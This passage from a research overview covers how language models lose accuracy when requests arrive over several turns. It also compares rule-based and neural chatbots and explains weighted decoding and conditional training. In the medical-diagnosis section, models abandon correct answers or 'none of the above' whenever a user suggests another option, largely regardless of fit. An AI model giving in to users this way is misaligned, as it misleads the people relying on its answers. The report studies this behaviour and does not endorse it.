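| Code | A Python function | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database | A database query | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
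| Actions | Commands to other programs | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Maths | The answer to a word problem | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summary | A summary with citations | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

The average loss over all models and tasks was 39%. This is a relative figure, so GPT-4.1's fall from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries counts as a loss of 51%. In the concat condition, models kept 95.1% of their full score, so the rewording did little harm. The researchers had already removed the instructions that rewording harmed most, but the comparison between the concat and sharded conditions is fair because both used the same pieces.

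Averaged over the 15 models, aptitude fell by 15%, from about 76 to 65, and unreliability rose by 112%, from about 24 to 50. These percentages are changes in different quantities and don't add up to the 39%. Together, these changes lowered the score of a bad run, at the 10th percentile, from just over 50 to about 15. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a good run fell from 83 to 71 and a bad one from 70 to 20.

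Stronger models were more reliable when they had the full instruction, but not when they got it in pieces. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

Splitting an instruction in two was enough to cause a large drop in performance. On 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 with the whole instruction to 38 with two pieces and 19 with eight. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on full instructions, but only from 41.0 to 29.7 in sharded conversations, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. Some randomness remains at that setting, and a single different word early in a conversation can change everything after it.

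The number of turns alone did not cause the drop. Laban and colleagues also had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate a German document two sentences at a time, and neither did noticeably worse than when given the whole document at once. The earlier part of a translation stays correct when a new sentence is added, whereas a new condition can change an entire database query.

### The drop in newer models

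The newest models in that experiment date from the spring of 2025. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with newer models and found that the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

The 33% needs some caution because The Decoder, a news site, cites a post on X for it, while Microsoft's project page, *Lost in Conversation*, has only the original 39%. The two percentages may also have different baselines, since The Decoder describes the new drop as the difference between sharded and concat, but the 39% compares sharded with full. Against concat, the original drop was about 36%, so the improvement may be only about three percentage points.

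There is a fuller account of recent models in Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, published in September. They ran five models on 627 instructions from the same six tasks and report the gap between full and sharded on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .137 |
| Grok 4.5 | .164 |
| GPT-4o | .193 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | .211 |
| Qwen3-14B | .224 |

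These gaps are absolute, so they cannot be compared directly with the 39% or the 33%. A fall from .80 to .60, for example, is a gap of .20 but a relative loss of 25%. Li and colleagues also scored only the last answer instead of the best one, which makes the sharded condition harder. In the table, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 lost less than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B, which are also newer, lost more. Grok had the highest score on full instructions but not the smallest gap, so a test with complete instructions is a poor guide to how much a model loses over a conversation.

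*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same problem outside these six tasks, in questions that require a model to combine several facts. Giving the models a search system improved their answers but did not remove the gap. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most when the questions came in pieces.

### Forgetting, answering too early or failing to ask?

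The models did not lose the pieces through truncation. Most of the tasks that Laban and colleagues used take up fewer than 8,000 tokens, and they left two models out of the summary task because its documents would not fit. But as with the customer who changes her booking from Friday to Saturday, a model can have a remark in its input and still not use it. The recap and snowball conditions test whether reminding the model helps. Here are the average scores on code, database queries, actions and maths:

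| Model | Full | Concat | Sharded | Recap | Snowball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

A recap made up only about half of the difference from the concat score, even though its last message contains the same information. Losing track of the pieces therefore can't be the only problem, and something in the earlier conversation must do harm even when the last message contains the whole request. Repeating the pieces at every turn helped less, but it is more practical, because software can't know in advance which message will be the user's last.

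Models used earlier turns somewhat unevenly. In the summary task, the user supplies new documents with each message, so citations show which messages the model drew on. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each were to documents from the second and third.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to models answering too early. A model that has been told what Josh paid for the house and the repairs, but not how much the value rose, may assume a sale price and calculate a profit. That assumption stays in the conversation, where it looks much like a fact. On code and maths, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. The researchers did not control when a model answered,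 so some of this difference may arise because the problems that tend to get early answers are also harder.

The answers contain further signs of old assumptions. In sharded conversations, the last attempt was 20% to 300% longer than an answer to a full instruction, depending on the task. Even working programs were 27% longer, which suggests that models patched earlier versions and left unnecessary parts in.

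The effect of failing to ask is harder to measure, because the simulated user reveals a new piece of information in each message whether or not the model asks for it. In this test, asking a question helps mainly because the model does it instead of guessing. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the user might leave things out and that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. It gained nearly seven points on code but lost six on actions. A frame-based booking system doesn't have this problem, because its rules prevent it from booking until every slot is full.

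### Removing the model's own replies

If early answers cause the loss, removing them should help. Li and colleagues took finished sharded conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from .550 to .577. This gain of .027 is small next to the gaps in their table, which average about .19. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by .223 on actions but fell by .133 on code, and DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by .149 across all tasks, while the other four models' scores rose. On pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures, raising the overall success rate from 69% to 75%.

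In 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced each of the model's earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged" or enough repetitions of the word to match the original length. The gains were .069 and .068, so the shorter input does not explain the improvement. The benefit of a second try does not fully explain it either. On 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, most of which had gone badly, scores were .358 higher when the replies were replaced than when the model rewrote its last answer with the replies left in.

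Code may get worse because the simulated user fits its messages to the model's replies. If the model asks whether the list should be in alphabetical order and the user says yes, that answer means very little once the question is gone. In that case, the experiment would understate how much the old replies hurt performance. The loss of the model's earlier draft doesn't seem to explain the drop, since models in the full and concat conditions have no draft either and do well.

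Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, there was at least one reply whose removal raised the score. On average, removing a reply raised the score in 31.5% of positions, left it unchanged in 57.6% and lowered it in 10.8%. The effect barely depended on how far the reply was from the end of the conversation, so a rule such as deleting the oldest replies would not pick out the harmful ones. Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the interventions with the largest effects, and only 71.7% gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

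Results from real conversations are similar. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took logs of people talking to chatbots and had four models answer the users' later messages with different parts of the history. GPT-5 compared each answer with the one the same model gave when it had the full history. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often produced better answers than the full history. Keeping only the latest exchange was often just as good. Removing all the chatbot's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and removing the entire history lowered it a lot.

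So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense without any of it. The old replies could also cause errors. In one conversation, a user asked for a program that groups data with the UMAP method, then asked to use t-SNE instead. When the input included its earlier program, the model carried over a setting that belonged only to UMAP, and the new program had a bug. The model got it right when the earlier program was left out.

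Huang and colleagues call this *context pollution*. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for it in GPT-5.2's answers in 150 conversations, and it flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). In the most common form, GPT-5.2 continued along the lines of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the problem disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This rules out length as the cause, but the result is not very surprising, because a model cannot carry over code that is no longer in its input.

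They also tried removing the replies from sharded maths problems, and accuracy partly recovered. Both studies therefore suggest that a model's own replies contribute to the loss, but neither supports deleting all of them. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether GPT-5.2 should see its earlier replies. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance but still used 87% of the tokens on average.

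### Training models to wait

A model that fails on a problem given in pieces can often solve it when given the whole problem in one message. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) use the model's behaviour in the single-message case to train it, in two stages, to handle problems given in pieces.

In the first stage, the model learns from example conversations. While information is missing, the example reply puts off the answer or asks for a specific detail. Once all the information is there, the reply is a correct solution that the model itself wrote when given the full problem in a single message.

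In the second stage, the model writes its own replies to a problem in pieces until the user has revealed everything. A copy of the original model gets all the pieces in one message and writes an answer. At each token of that answer, the training program compares the probabilities that the two assign to the next token and adjusts the first model to reduce the difference:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{t \in Y} D_{JS}\left(p_t^{\text{single}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{multi}}\right)$$

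Here $Y$ is the set of positions in the answer. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The model therefore learns to answer after a conversation as it would answer a single message, without a stronger model as its teacher.

The table shows accuracy on maths problems that the models had not seen in training.

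| Model | One message, before training | In pieces, before training | In pieces, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

Training closed 75% to 100% of the gap. Four methods that left the model unchanged, such as telling it to wait for all the information, had little effect or made results worse. The trained models also did much better on database queries and actions after a small amount of extra training on each. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, went from 31.4% to 62.0% on database queries given in pieces, close to its 65.4% with a single message. Only the smallest model got clearly worse on problems that came in one message, losing 7.6 points.

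The first stage, which teaches the model to wait before answering, raised Llama-3.1-8B from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second raised it to 71.7%. Waiting therefore accounts for part of the recovery, but the model also had to learn to use what the user had said over several turns. These two effects can't be fully separated, because after the first stage models tended to put off answering for too long, and the second stage may partly have corrected that.

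Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap comes from behaviour, not a lack of ability. The evidence is strong for these models and this kind of conversation. But the training conversations had the same structure as the test, with a cooperative user who always supplies the missing details. Accuracy stayed about the same in a small additional test where the user gave false values and corrected them later. The method has not yet been shown to work on the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

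### Wrong suggestions and old drafts

A model can also go wrong in a conversation when it has all the facts from the start. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on multiple-choice questions about medical cases. The model first chooses between the right diagnosis and a wrong one. The user then suggests the other wrong options one at a time, and each time the model can keep its answer or switch.

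Choosing between two options is easier than choosing among four, but each further choice gives the model another chance to go wrong. If a model gets the first choice right 95% of the time and resists each of two further suggestions 90% of the time, it finishes with the right answer in 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 77% of cases. On the questions from American medical licensing exams, 14 of the 17 models ended up less accurate than when they saw all the options at once.

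Models were even worse at sticking to "none of the above". This test left out the right answer, so the model should have rejected every suggestion. On real cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 percentage points when it had to keep a correct answer, but 29.5 when it had to keep rejecting wrong ones. When models did abandon "none of the above", they often switched to a right suggestion and a wrong one at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. Such a model is responding to the user having made a suggestion, largely regardless of whether it fits the case. This failure is closer to giving in than to forgetting, since the case description is still in the conversation.

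MultiChallenge, a test from Scale Labs, covers more ordinary conversations. It scores whether a model keeps to earlier instructions, recalls what the user has said, stays consistent with its own replies and correctly revises a text over several versions. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, March 2026) lists the best overall scores as 65.67 for Gemini 3 Pro, 63.41 for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 63.19 for GPT-5 Thinking. Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking scored 58.97.

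Models scored highest on recalling what the user had said, with Gemini 3 Pro at 81.96%. Revising texts was the hardest task, with a best score of 57.50% and an average of about 38.5%. This fits the evidence that models have more trouble with their own earlier output than with the user's remarks, although the revision tasks may just be harder. MultiChallenge has no single-message version of its tasks, so its scores don't show how much a model loses because of the conversation. The scores are also dated, since the leading models in the update came out in late 2025.

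### From simulated users to real ones

The central experiments depend on a language model that plays the user. Laban and colleagues checked a sample of the conversations by hand and judged about 98% of them valid, so the simulated user rarely made serious mistakes. The larger doubt is whether real people behave like the simulated user, which states its goal at the start, reveals every necessary detail by the end, and never gets confused or gives up. Laban and colleagues therefore believe their figures probably understate the loss with real users.

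There are also reasons to expect a smaller loss in ordinary conversations. In a sharded conversation, the right answer depends on every piece, so one bad assumption can make the answer wrong. In the chat logs that Huang and colleagues examined, more than a third of the later messages did not depend on the history. They also point out that people change the subject, which the sharded setup does not allow. All six tasks are in English and have answers that software can score, so they provide little evidence about conversations in which someone wants advice or help with a story. The 33% figure does not mean that a third of ordinary conversations fail.

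Incomplete requests are common, however. Laban and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had a task's full instructions in front of them but gave a chatbot all of them only 34% of the time. The effect of users who change their minds is less clear. Laban suggested in The Decoder that they would cause steeper drops in performance, but when he and Tack tested GPT-5.5, simple corrections did little harm.

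Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to gather everything they have told it so far, then paste the result into a new conversation. This turns a sharded conversation into something like the concat condition, in which models kept about 95% of their score. It works only if the user's own messages contain the whole request. In one of the chat logs, a user had asked for references and later wrote, "The second one is not working." A new conversation would also need the model's list of references.

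## What happens when the two kinds are tested side by side?

Most of the experiments described so far tested one kind of system at a time, so they cannot show whether a scripted chatbot would have handled the same conversations better. Two studies from 2021 and 2022 compared both kinds directly, one in casual chat and one in film recommendation. Their neural systems were much weaker than today's language models, so their error rates are out of date, but the comparisons can still show whether rule-based and neural systems fail in the different ways their mechanisms suggest.

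### A competition winner built mostly from rules

The rule-based system in the chat study was Emora, which a team at Emory University built for the Alexa Prize. In this competition, users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa talked to university teams' chatbots and rated the conversations. Emora won the third round in August 2020, according to Emory NLP's profile of Sarah Finch, one of the team's leaders.

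The chatbot Emora used rules to produce its replies (Finch, Finch and colleagues, 2020). A state machine chose each reply, mainly from templates the team had written by hand, which they found the most reliable way to make the chatbot sound natural. Neural networks and hand-written patterns helped to classify the topic and intent of the user's message, but the paper describes no network that composes replies.

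The team also made the state machine less rigid. A table listed the topics that a user could switch to from any state, and a stack stored places in the conversation to return to. In one sample conversation about the pandemic, the user mentions that her school has moved its courses online. Emora asks how she likes them and then returns to the pandemic. It also stores that she is a student and asks several turns later whether she likes school.

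Still, somebody had to write each of these paths. At first, when Emora asked users about their day, it gave every answer a generic acknowledgement and changed the subject. The team collected answers for a month and wrote replies for the most common ones, such as work, school, errands, chores and video games. Emora could hold a specific conversation about each of twenty popular video games. If the user's favourite was any other game, it asked for its genre.

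Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) note in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* that most Alexa Prize chatbots used rule-based methods to keep their replies interesting and consistent, and that Emora had the highest final score of any entrant up to then. So rules could satisfy real users, at least by the standards of 2020. The competition did not show that rules worked better than neural generation, because nobody had compared these chatbots with the leading neural models from research laboratories.

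### Labelling every reply

Finch, Finch and Choi made that comparison with three neural chatbots. Blender2, the successor to Blender, ran without its web search because the search made it too slow for the test. Blender-Decode generated several replies with Blender and used a classifier to pick the one that least contradicted the conversation. BART-FiD-RAG was one of the retrieval systems that Shuster and colleagues had built.

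In the main study, 46 undergraduates held 400 typed conversations, 100 with each chatbot. They could talk about anything, but each conversation had to have at least 30 messages, about half of them from the chatbot.

Researchers often ask people to rate a whole conversation, for example by scoring its consistency from 1 to 5. Two people may give different scores because they noticed different replies or have different standards. Finch and colleagues developed ABC-Eval, in which annotators instead answer yes-or-no questions about every reply. The questions cover 16 behaviours, split into eight tasks so that nobody has to watch for all of them at once. Before starting a task, annotators practised on three conversations, and those who made too many mistakes on the third could not take part.

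*Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) gives examples of these errors. One user says that he has no trip planned, and the chatbot wishes him a wonderful trip, which violates common sense. Another user mentions a younger brother, and the chatbot later asks whether she is older than him, which is a repetition. In a third example, the chatbot says it has never heard of the singer Doja Cat but, one message later, calls her album amazing, which contradicts its earlier message.

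The table combines figures from the two papers. The shares in the third column come from 1,634 replies in 108 of the conversations, each labelled by two people. "Overlap" shows how often the two people flagged the same replies. If each flagged 100 replies as self-contradictions, about 44 would be the same. The last column shows how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly in a test with 32 conversations per chatbot.

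| Error | Share of replies, full study | Share of replies, 108 conversations | Overlap between annotators | Pairs of chatbots that differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violates common sense | 15–20% | 20% | 56% | 2 of 6 |
| Irrelevant | 10–20% | 16% | 54% | 2 of 6 |
| Lacks empathy | 5–15% | 14% | 52% | 5 of 6 |
| Ignores the user | about 10% | 10% | 62% | 2 of 6 |
| Contradicts the user | about 5% | 9% | 49% | 1 of 6 |
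| Repeats something | about 5% | 8% | 59% | 3 of 6 |
| States a false fact | under 1% for Blender2 | 7% | 68% | 6 of 6 |
| Contradicts itself | about 5% | 6% | 44% | 5 of 6 |

With about 15 replies per conversation, a rate of 20% means about three violations of common sense in a typical chat. The exact rates are uncertain because annotators often disagreed about which replies contained an error. *Enriching Open-Domain Dialogue Models with Predictive Social Commonsense* (Finch, 2024), a dissertation that covers the same data, reports a rate of about 10% of replies for self-contradictions and contradictions of the user, which may be the combined rate.

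Labelling is also expensive, which helps to explain why such comparisons are small. The full set of ABC-Eval labels cost about $3,400. In the 2023 paper, Finch and colleagues tried to replace the annotators with ChatGPT-3.5, at about two cents for each behaviour in each conversation. It flagged 696 of the 1,634 replies for ignoring the user, whereas people flagged 170.

### Did the rule-based chatbot fail differently?

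The results only partly support the 2021 Emory report's description of how rules and neural networks differ. If that description is correct, Emora should have contradicted users and stated false facts less often than the neural chatbots. It should also have ignored users or gone off topic more often, because its developers could not foresee everything that students would say.

Of these labels, contradicting the user is the closest to forgetting context, and the test found a difference in only one of the six pairs of chatbots. Emora is in three of those pairs, so the test could not distinguish it from at least two of the three neural chatbots. The test could have missed small differences. With about 480 replies per chatbot, two chatbots with rates near 5% would have to differ by almost three percentage points for the test to detect it. Finch and colleagues also warn that the four rates may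 be similar by coincidence. But the test should have detected a difference if Emora had almost never contradicted users while the others did so in 5% to 10% of their replies.

Emora may have had no large advantage because it stored only what its rules extracted. It had a rule that recognised students, for example, but if a user said that dogs frightened her and no rule covered fears, Emora could still follow its script about pets and ask whether she would like a puppy. Most of what people say in a casual chat does not fit into a slot, unlike a restaurant booking, where nearly everything that matters does.

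All six pairs of chatbots differed in how often they stated false facts, so the neural chatbots differed from each other as well as from Emora. Knowing that a chatbot was neural was therefore a poor guide to how often it would get facts wrong. Blender2 stated a false fact in under 1% of its replies and used a correct one in about 20%. If the four chatbots contributed equally to the 108 conversations, the other three must have averaged nearly 10%. The number of differing pairs does not show which chatbot in each pair did better, so it cannot confirm that rules kept Emora accurate.

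Self-contradiction differed in five pairs, so Emora must have differed from at least two of the neural chatbots. The team had tried to prevent such errors by giving Emora a fixed character, a student who loves the outdoors and has a dog. None of this was true, but it doesn't count as a false fact in ABC-Eval, where that label covers only encyclopedic or expert knowledge. A neural chatbot may also claim to have a dog, but then deny it ten messages later. Emora's rules let the team choose its untrue claims and keep them consistent.

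The evidence on relevance is weaker, because only two pairs of systems differed significantly. Nearly 90% of the replies from Blender2 and BART-FiD-RAG were relevant, so the irrelevance rates close to 20% must have come from Emora, Blender-Decode or both. Those rates would fit a script that returns to its planned topic.

In a small pilot of how much people liked the chatbots, ten students rated conversations from 1 to 5. Emora averaged 3.3, against 3.5 for BART-FiD-RAG, 3.8 for Blender2 and 4.1 for Blender-Decode. With ten conversations per chatbot, even the largest of these gaps could be due to chance. Two other neural models scored so badly, at 1.9 and 1.1, that the researchers left them out of the main study. One of them, CEM, had learned to write empathetic replies to single messages. It answered "I am sure you will do great!" when a student asked what it did for work.

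Differences in conditions may help explain why Emora, a competition winner, received only a modest rating in the study. The students typed and the study required 30 messages, while Alexa users spoke and could stop at any time. Emora's scripts were also more than a year old by the time of the study.

### The errors that users minded

After each conversation in the main study, the students rated its overall quality. Finch and colleagues then tested how well each label predicted these ratings. Violations of common sense were among the strongest predictors, and Finch counts contradicting the user among them too. Ratings were also closely related to whether the chatbot understood emotions, stayed relevant and remained consistent. Correct and incorrect uses of facts both predicted the ratings poorly.

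These relationships were all weak. No single label explained much more than a tenth of the variation in quality, and all 16 together explained less than a third. Two chatbots with the same error rates could still receive quite different ratings.

An earlier experiment with Emora also suggests that facts matter little to people who want to chat. For three days in April 2020, half of its users heard an opening that focused on facts about the pandemic, and the other half heard one about opinions and how the pandemic was affecting them. Finch and colleagues report average ratings of 3.59 for the factual opening and 3.73 for the other. The difference was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10), and both openings were scripted, so the experiment compared content rather than technology.

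A developer who wants people to enjoy a casual chat should therefore worry more about incoherence and forgotten remarks than about false facts. False facts can still do harm, because a user's rating can reflect only what the user notices. Even the annotators needed time to find factual errors, and checking facts was the most expensive of the eight tasks, at $1.96 per conversation, compared with $0.44 for spotting offensive language.

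### A few dozen rules against two trained recommenders

Film recommendation is closer to a practical task, and here a simple rule-based system did better. Manzoor and Jannach (2021), in *Conversational Recommendation based on End-to-end Learning*, tested two neural systems, DeepCRS and KBRD. Both had learned from ReDial, a collection of conversations in which one person recommends films to another. DeepCRS's developers had shown that people preferred its replies to those of an older neural model, and KBRD's developers had shown that it scored better than DeepCRS, but neither result showed how often the systems failed.

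Manzoor and Jannach took 70 human conversations from ReDial and had each system write its own replies in place of the recommender's. Two judges per system decided whether each reply was meaningful at that point in the conversation. They agreed on more than 92% of the replies, although they had received no definition of "meaningful". In one case that was easy to agree on, a user had praised the superhero film *Avengers: Infinity War* and the system suggested *The Secret Life of Pets*, an animated comedy.

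Manzoor and Jannach then built a rule-based competitor out of a few dozen if-statements. It searched the user's message for keywords, assigned it to one of five main intents and picked a prewritten sentence. To recommend a film, it looked for one of the requested genre or one similar to the film the user had last mentioned. It considered only the most popular 15% of films, to avoid suggesting obscure ones.

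For this second test, 58 people rated replies from all three systems on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written each reply. They saw 522 situations from another 70 conversations.

| Measure | DeepCRS | KBRD | Rule-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that made no sense | 31% | 42% | not judged |
| The same, without small talk | 38% | 51% | not judged |
| Recommendations that made no sense | 40% | 45% | not judged |
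| Conversations without any problem | 5 of 70 | 5 of 70 | not judged |
| Average rating in the second test | 3.07 | 3.52 | 3.77 |
| Repeated recommendations | 19 | 32 | none, by design |
| Failures to answer a specific question | 18 | 13 | 15 |

The figures that exclude small talk follow from Manzoor and Jannach's counts. They are a better guide to the systems' usefulness, because greetings and goodbyes are easy to get right. In 36% of the conversations, DeepCRS made no sensible recommendations.

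The rule-based system's lead over KBRD is too large to be due to chance, but a quarter of a point is small compared with how widely individual ratings varied. The errors in the table are more informative. The neural systems sometimes recommended the same film twice in a conversation. The rule-based system could not, because one of its rules excluded films it had already suggested. It was no better than the others at answering specific questions. When asked what a film was about, it might reply that it had not seen the film yet, because it had no way to look up the plot.

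The two neural systems also composed almost nothing new. DeepCRS used 46 different sentences in 399 replies, all taken from the training conversations apart from small changes in word order. KBRD used 159, of which most were also copies or rearrangements, five were new, and eleven were broken. Both systems were in effect choosing from a stock of human sentences, as the rule-based system did, but without rules that a designer could read or correct. Their defeat is therefore weak evidence about models that compose their replies, as current language models do.

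The test also suited the rules, which Manzoor and Jannach had written for the kinds of conversation found in ReDial. Raters judged one reply at a time, in conversations that two people had already completed, so no system had to deal with a user's reaction to its earlier mistakes. Manzoor and Jannach do not conclude that rules are better in general. They expect their system to work poorly for products other than films, and perhaps even for other collections of conversations about films.

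## What does it cost to control a neural model's output?

The developer of a rule-based system can fix a bad reply by finding and rewriting the rule that produced it. A neural model has no such rule, so developers have to change its training, intervene as it picks each word, or add instructions to its input.

Most of these methods steer the model by raising or lowering the probability of certain outputs. A hard constraint sets the probability of some outputs to zero. For example, if a restaurant's owner steers a model away from the word "free", customers will still see it on rare occasions. They will never see it if the software removes "free" from the candidate words at every step, although the model can still write "at no charge".

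### Control tokens and weighted words

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of steering a chatbot. In the first, conditional training, a program labels every reply in the training data with the attribute the developer wants to control. To control specificity, for example, the program sorts replies into ten levels by the average rareness of their words. The model receives the label $z$ along with the conversation $x$ and learns the probability $P(y \mid x, z)$ of a reply $y$. After training, the developer chooses $z$. Control tokens work this way, including those in the model that hallucinated less on Wizard of Wikipedia but was less cooperative.

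The second method, weighted decoding, leaves the training alone and changes how the program scores each candidate for the next word:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log P(w \mid x, y_{<t}) + \sum_i \lambda_i f_i(w)$$

The first term is the model's log-probability for the word $w$, given the conversation and the reply so far. Each feature $f_i$ measures a property of the word, such as its rarity, and the developer sets its weight $\lambda_i$.

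Suppose a restaurant's chatbot has begun a reply with "Today the chef recommends the", and the owner wants less bland replies. The only feature is a word's rareness, scored from 0 to 1.

| Next word | Probability | Rareness | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 6 | Score at weight 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 0.60 | 0.1 | −0.51 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| bouillabaisse | 0.10 | 0.5 | −2.30 | 0.70 | 3.70 |
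| zeitgeist | 0.001 | 0.9 | −6.91 | −1.51 | 3.89 |

Without control, the model completes "The chef recommends the" with "soup". With a weight of 6 on rareness, it chooses "bouillabaisse", as intended. With a weight of 12, it chooses "zeitgeist", because the reward for rareness outweighs the very low probability the model gives that word in this context.

Even with the weight of 6, the program may not pick "bouillabaisse" if it samples words at random instead of taking the top one. With only these three candidates, it would pick "bouillabaisse" 60% of the time, "soup" 33% and "zeitgeist" 7%. A weight of minus infinity turns the same formula into a hard constraint, because no log-probability can make up for it. See and colleagues used this setting to stop their chatbot from repeating words.

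### Ratings at different strengths of control

See and colleagues controlled four attributes: repetition, specificity, how closely a reply relates to the user's last message, and how often the chatbot asks questions. Their model was a small LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on 2.5 million pairs of Twitter messages and then on PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people playing assigned characters. They tested 28 settings. For each, more than 100 paid workers chatted with the model for six turns and then rated the conversation, mostly on scales from 1 to 4.

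| Setting | Enjoyable | Fluent | Makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human partner | 3.31 | 3.66 | 3.84 |
| No control | 2.35 | 3.23 | 3.40 |
| Less repetition | 2.89 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Less repetition, questions in 66% of replies | 3.07 | 3.67 | 3.53 |
| Less repetition, rarer words (weight 4) | 2.99 | 3.65 | 3.63 |
| Less repetition, rarer words (weight 8) | 2.40 | 2.67 | 2.91 |
| Strict repetition control, no relatedness control | 3.01 | 3.72 | 3.73 |
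| Strict repetition control, related words (weight 5) | 2.88 | 3.51 | 3.49 |
| Strict repetition control, related words (weight 13) | 2.10 | 2.54 | 2.70 |

Reducing repetition helped most, and it improved fluency along with everything else. Without control, 47% of the word pairs in the chatbot's replies had appeared in its earlier replies, compared with under 5% in human conversation. The smaller gains are less certain. With about 100 raters per setting, a difference of less than a quarter of a point may be due to chance, and the gain from extra questions was smaller than that.

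People in PersonaChat asked a question in 29% of their messages, but workers most enjoyed talking to a chatbot when it asked one in 66% of its messages. They rated it the best listener when it asked one in 49%. Even when nearly every reply contained a question, only 12% of workers complained that there were too many. The workers had been told to get to know their partner, so people booking a table may well be less patient.

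Strong control of specificity made responses worse because the feature rewards rare words whether or not they fit the sentence. When a user mentioned studying law, the uncontrolled model answered "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a weight of 3 on this feature, it added a sensible question about how long the user had been studying. At 7, it wrote that it had "majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced gibberish.

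The relatedness feature measures how similar a word's meaning is to the user's last message. When the feature's weight was 5, the chatbot answered a question about going for coffee by saying that it usually went to Starbucks. At a weight of 11, its answer became a list of drinks. A list of words about coffee scores higher on this feature than a sentence does, because words such as "I" and "at" have little to do with coffee.

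No strength of relatedness control improved the ratings, which surprised See and colleagues. They had read 100 sample replies and judged that the model ignored the user less at a weight of 5, but the workers rated it a slightly worse listener at that weight. See and colleagues suggest that the workers were more bothered by slight nonsense than the researchers were, and less bothered by bland, unrelated replies.

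Control can also make a chatbot more interesting but less fluent. When workers compared finished conversations side by side, 84% preferred the model with a rareness weight of 6 to the one with repetition control alone. The preferred model's fluency rating was 3.52, compared with 3.66 for the other.

Conditional training was safer than weighted decoding because the model had learned from real replies what a specific one looks like. Even at high settings, its replies to the law student made sense, though they varied less. But the method needs examples, so it could not teach the model to avoid severe repetition, which is rare in human conversation. The model also learned only a weak link between a reply and the user's message.

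The controls also interfered with each other. A model trained to ask a question in every reply did so 98% of the time, but only 80% once the researchers discouraged repeated word pairs. Many questions need pairs such as "do you" or "what is", which the model had already used. The researchers solved this by applying the repetition penalty only when ranking finished replies, not while generating them.

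With control, the chatbot matched the enjoyment score of a competition winner trained on about twelve times as much text. In a later blog post, See describes the search for good settings as long and laborious. She also notes that beam search, the method used to pick words, was a major cause of repetition. Beam search looks for the most probable reply overall. Random sampling may produce less repetition, so some of the benefit of control came from reducing repetition that another method might have avoided.

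### Guiding a model with a classifier

Some attributes are hard to attach to single words. "I expected worse" is a fairly positive remark, although "worse" is a negative word. A classifier that reads a whole passage can do better, and Bayes' rule shows how to combine it with a language model:

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\, p(a \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the language model's probability for a text $x$, and $p(a \mid x)$ is the classifier's probability that the text has the attribute $a$. Suppose the model assigns "Great choice" a probability of 0.20 and "Bad choice" 0.05, and the classifier assigns them probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 of being negative. The products are 0.020 and 0.045. If these are the only two options, the chance of "Bad choice" rises from 20% to 69%. Taking logarithms turns the rule into weighted decoding with a single feature, $\log p(a \mid x)$, and a weight of 1.

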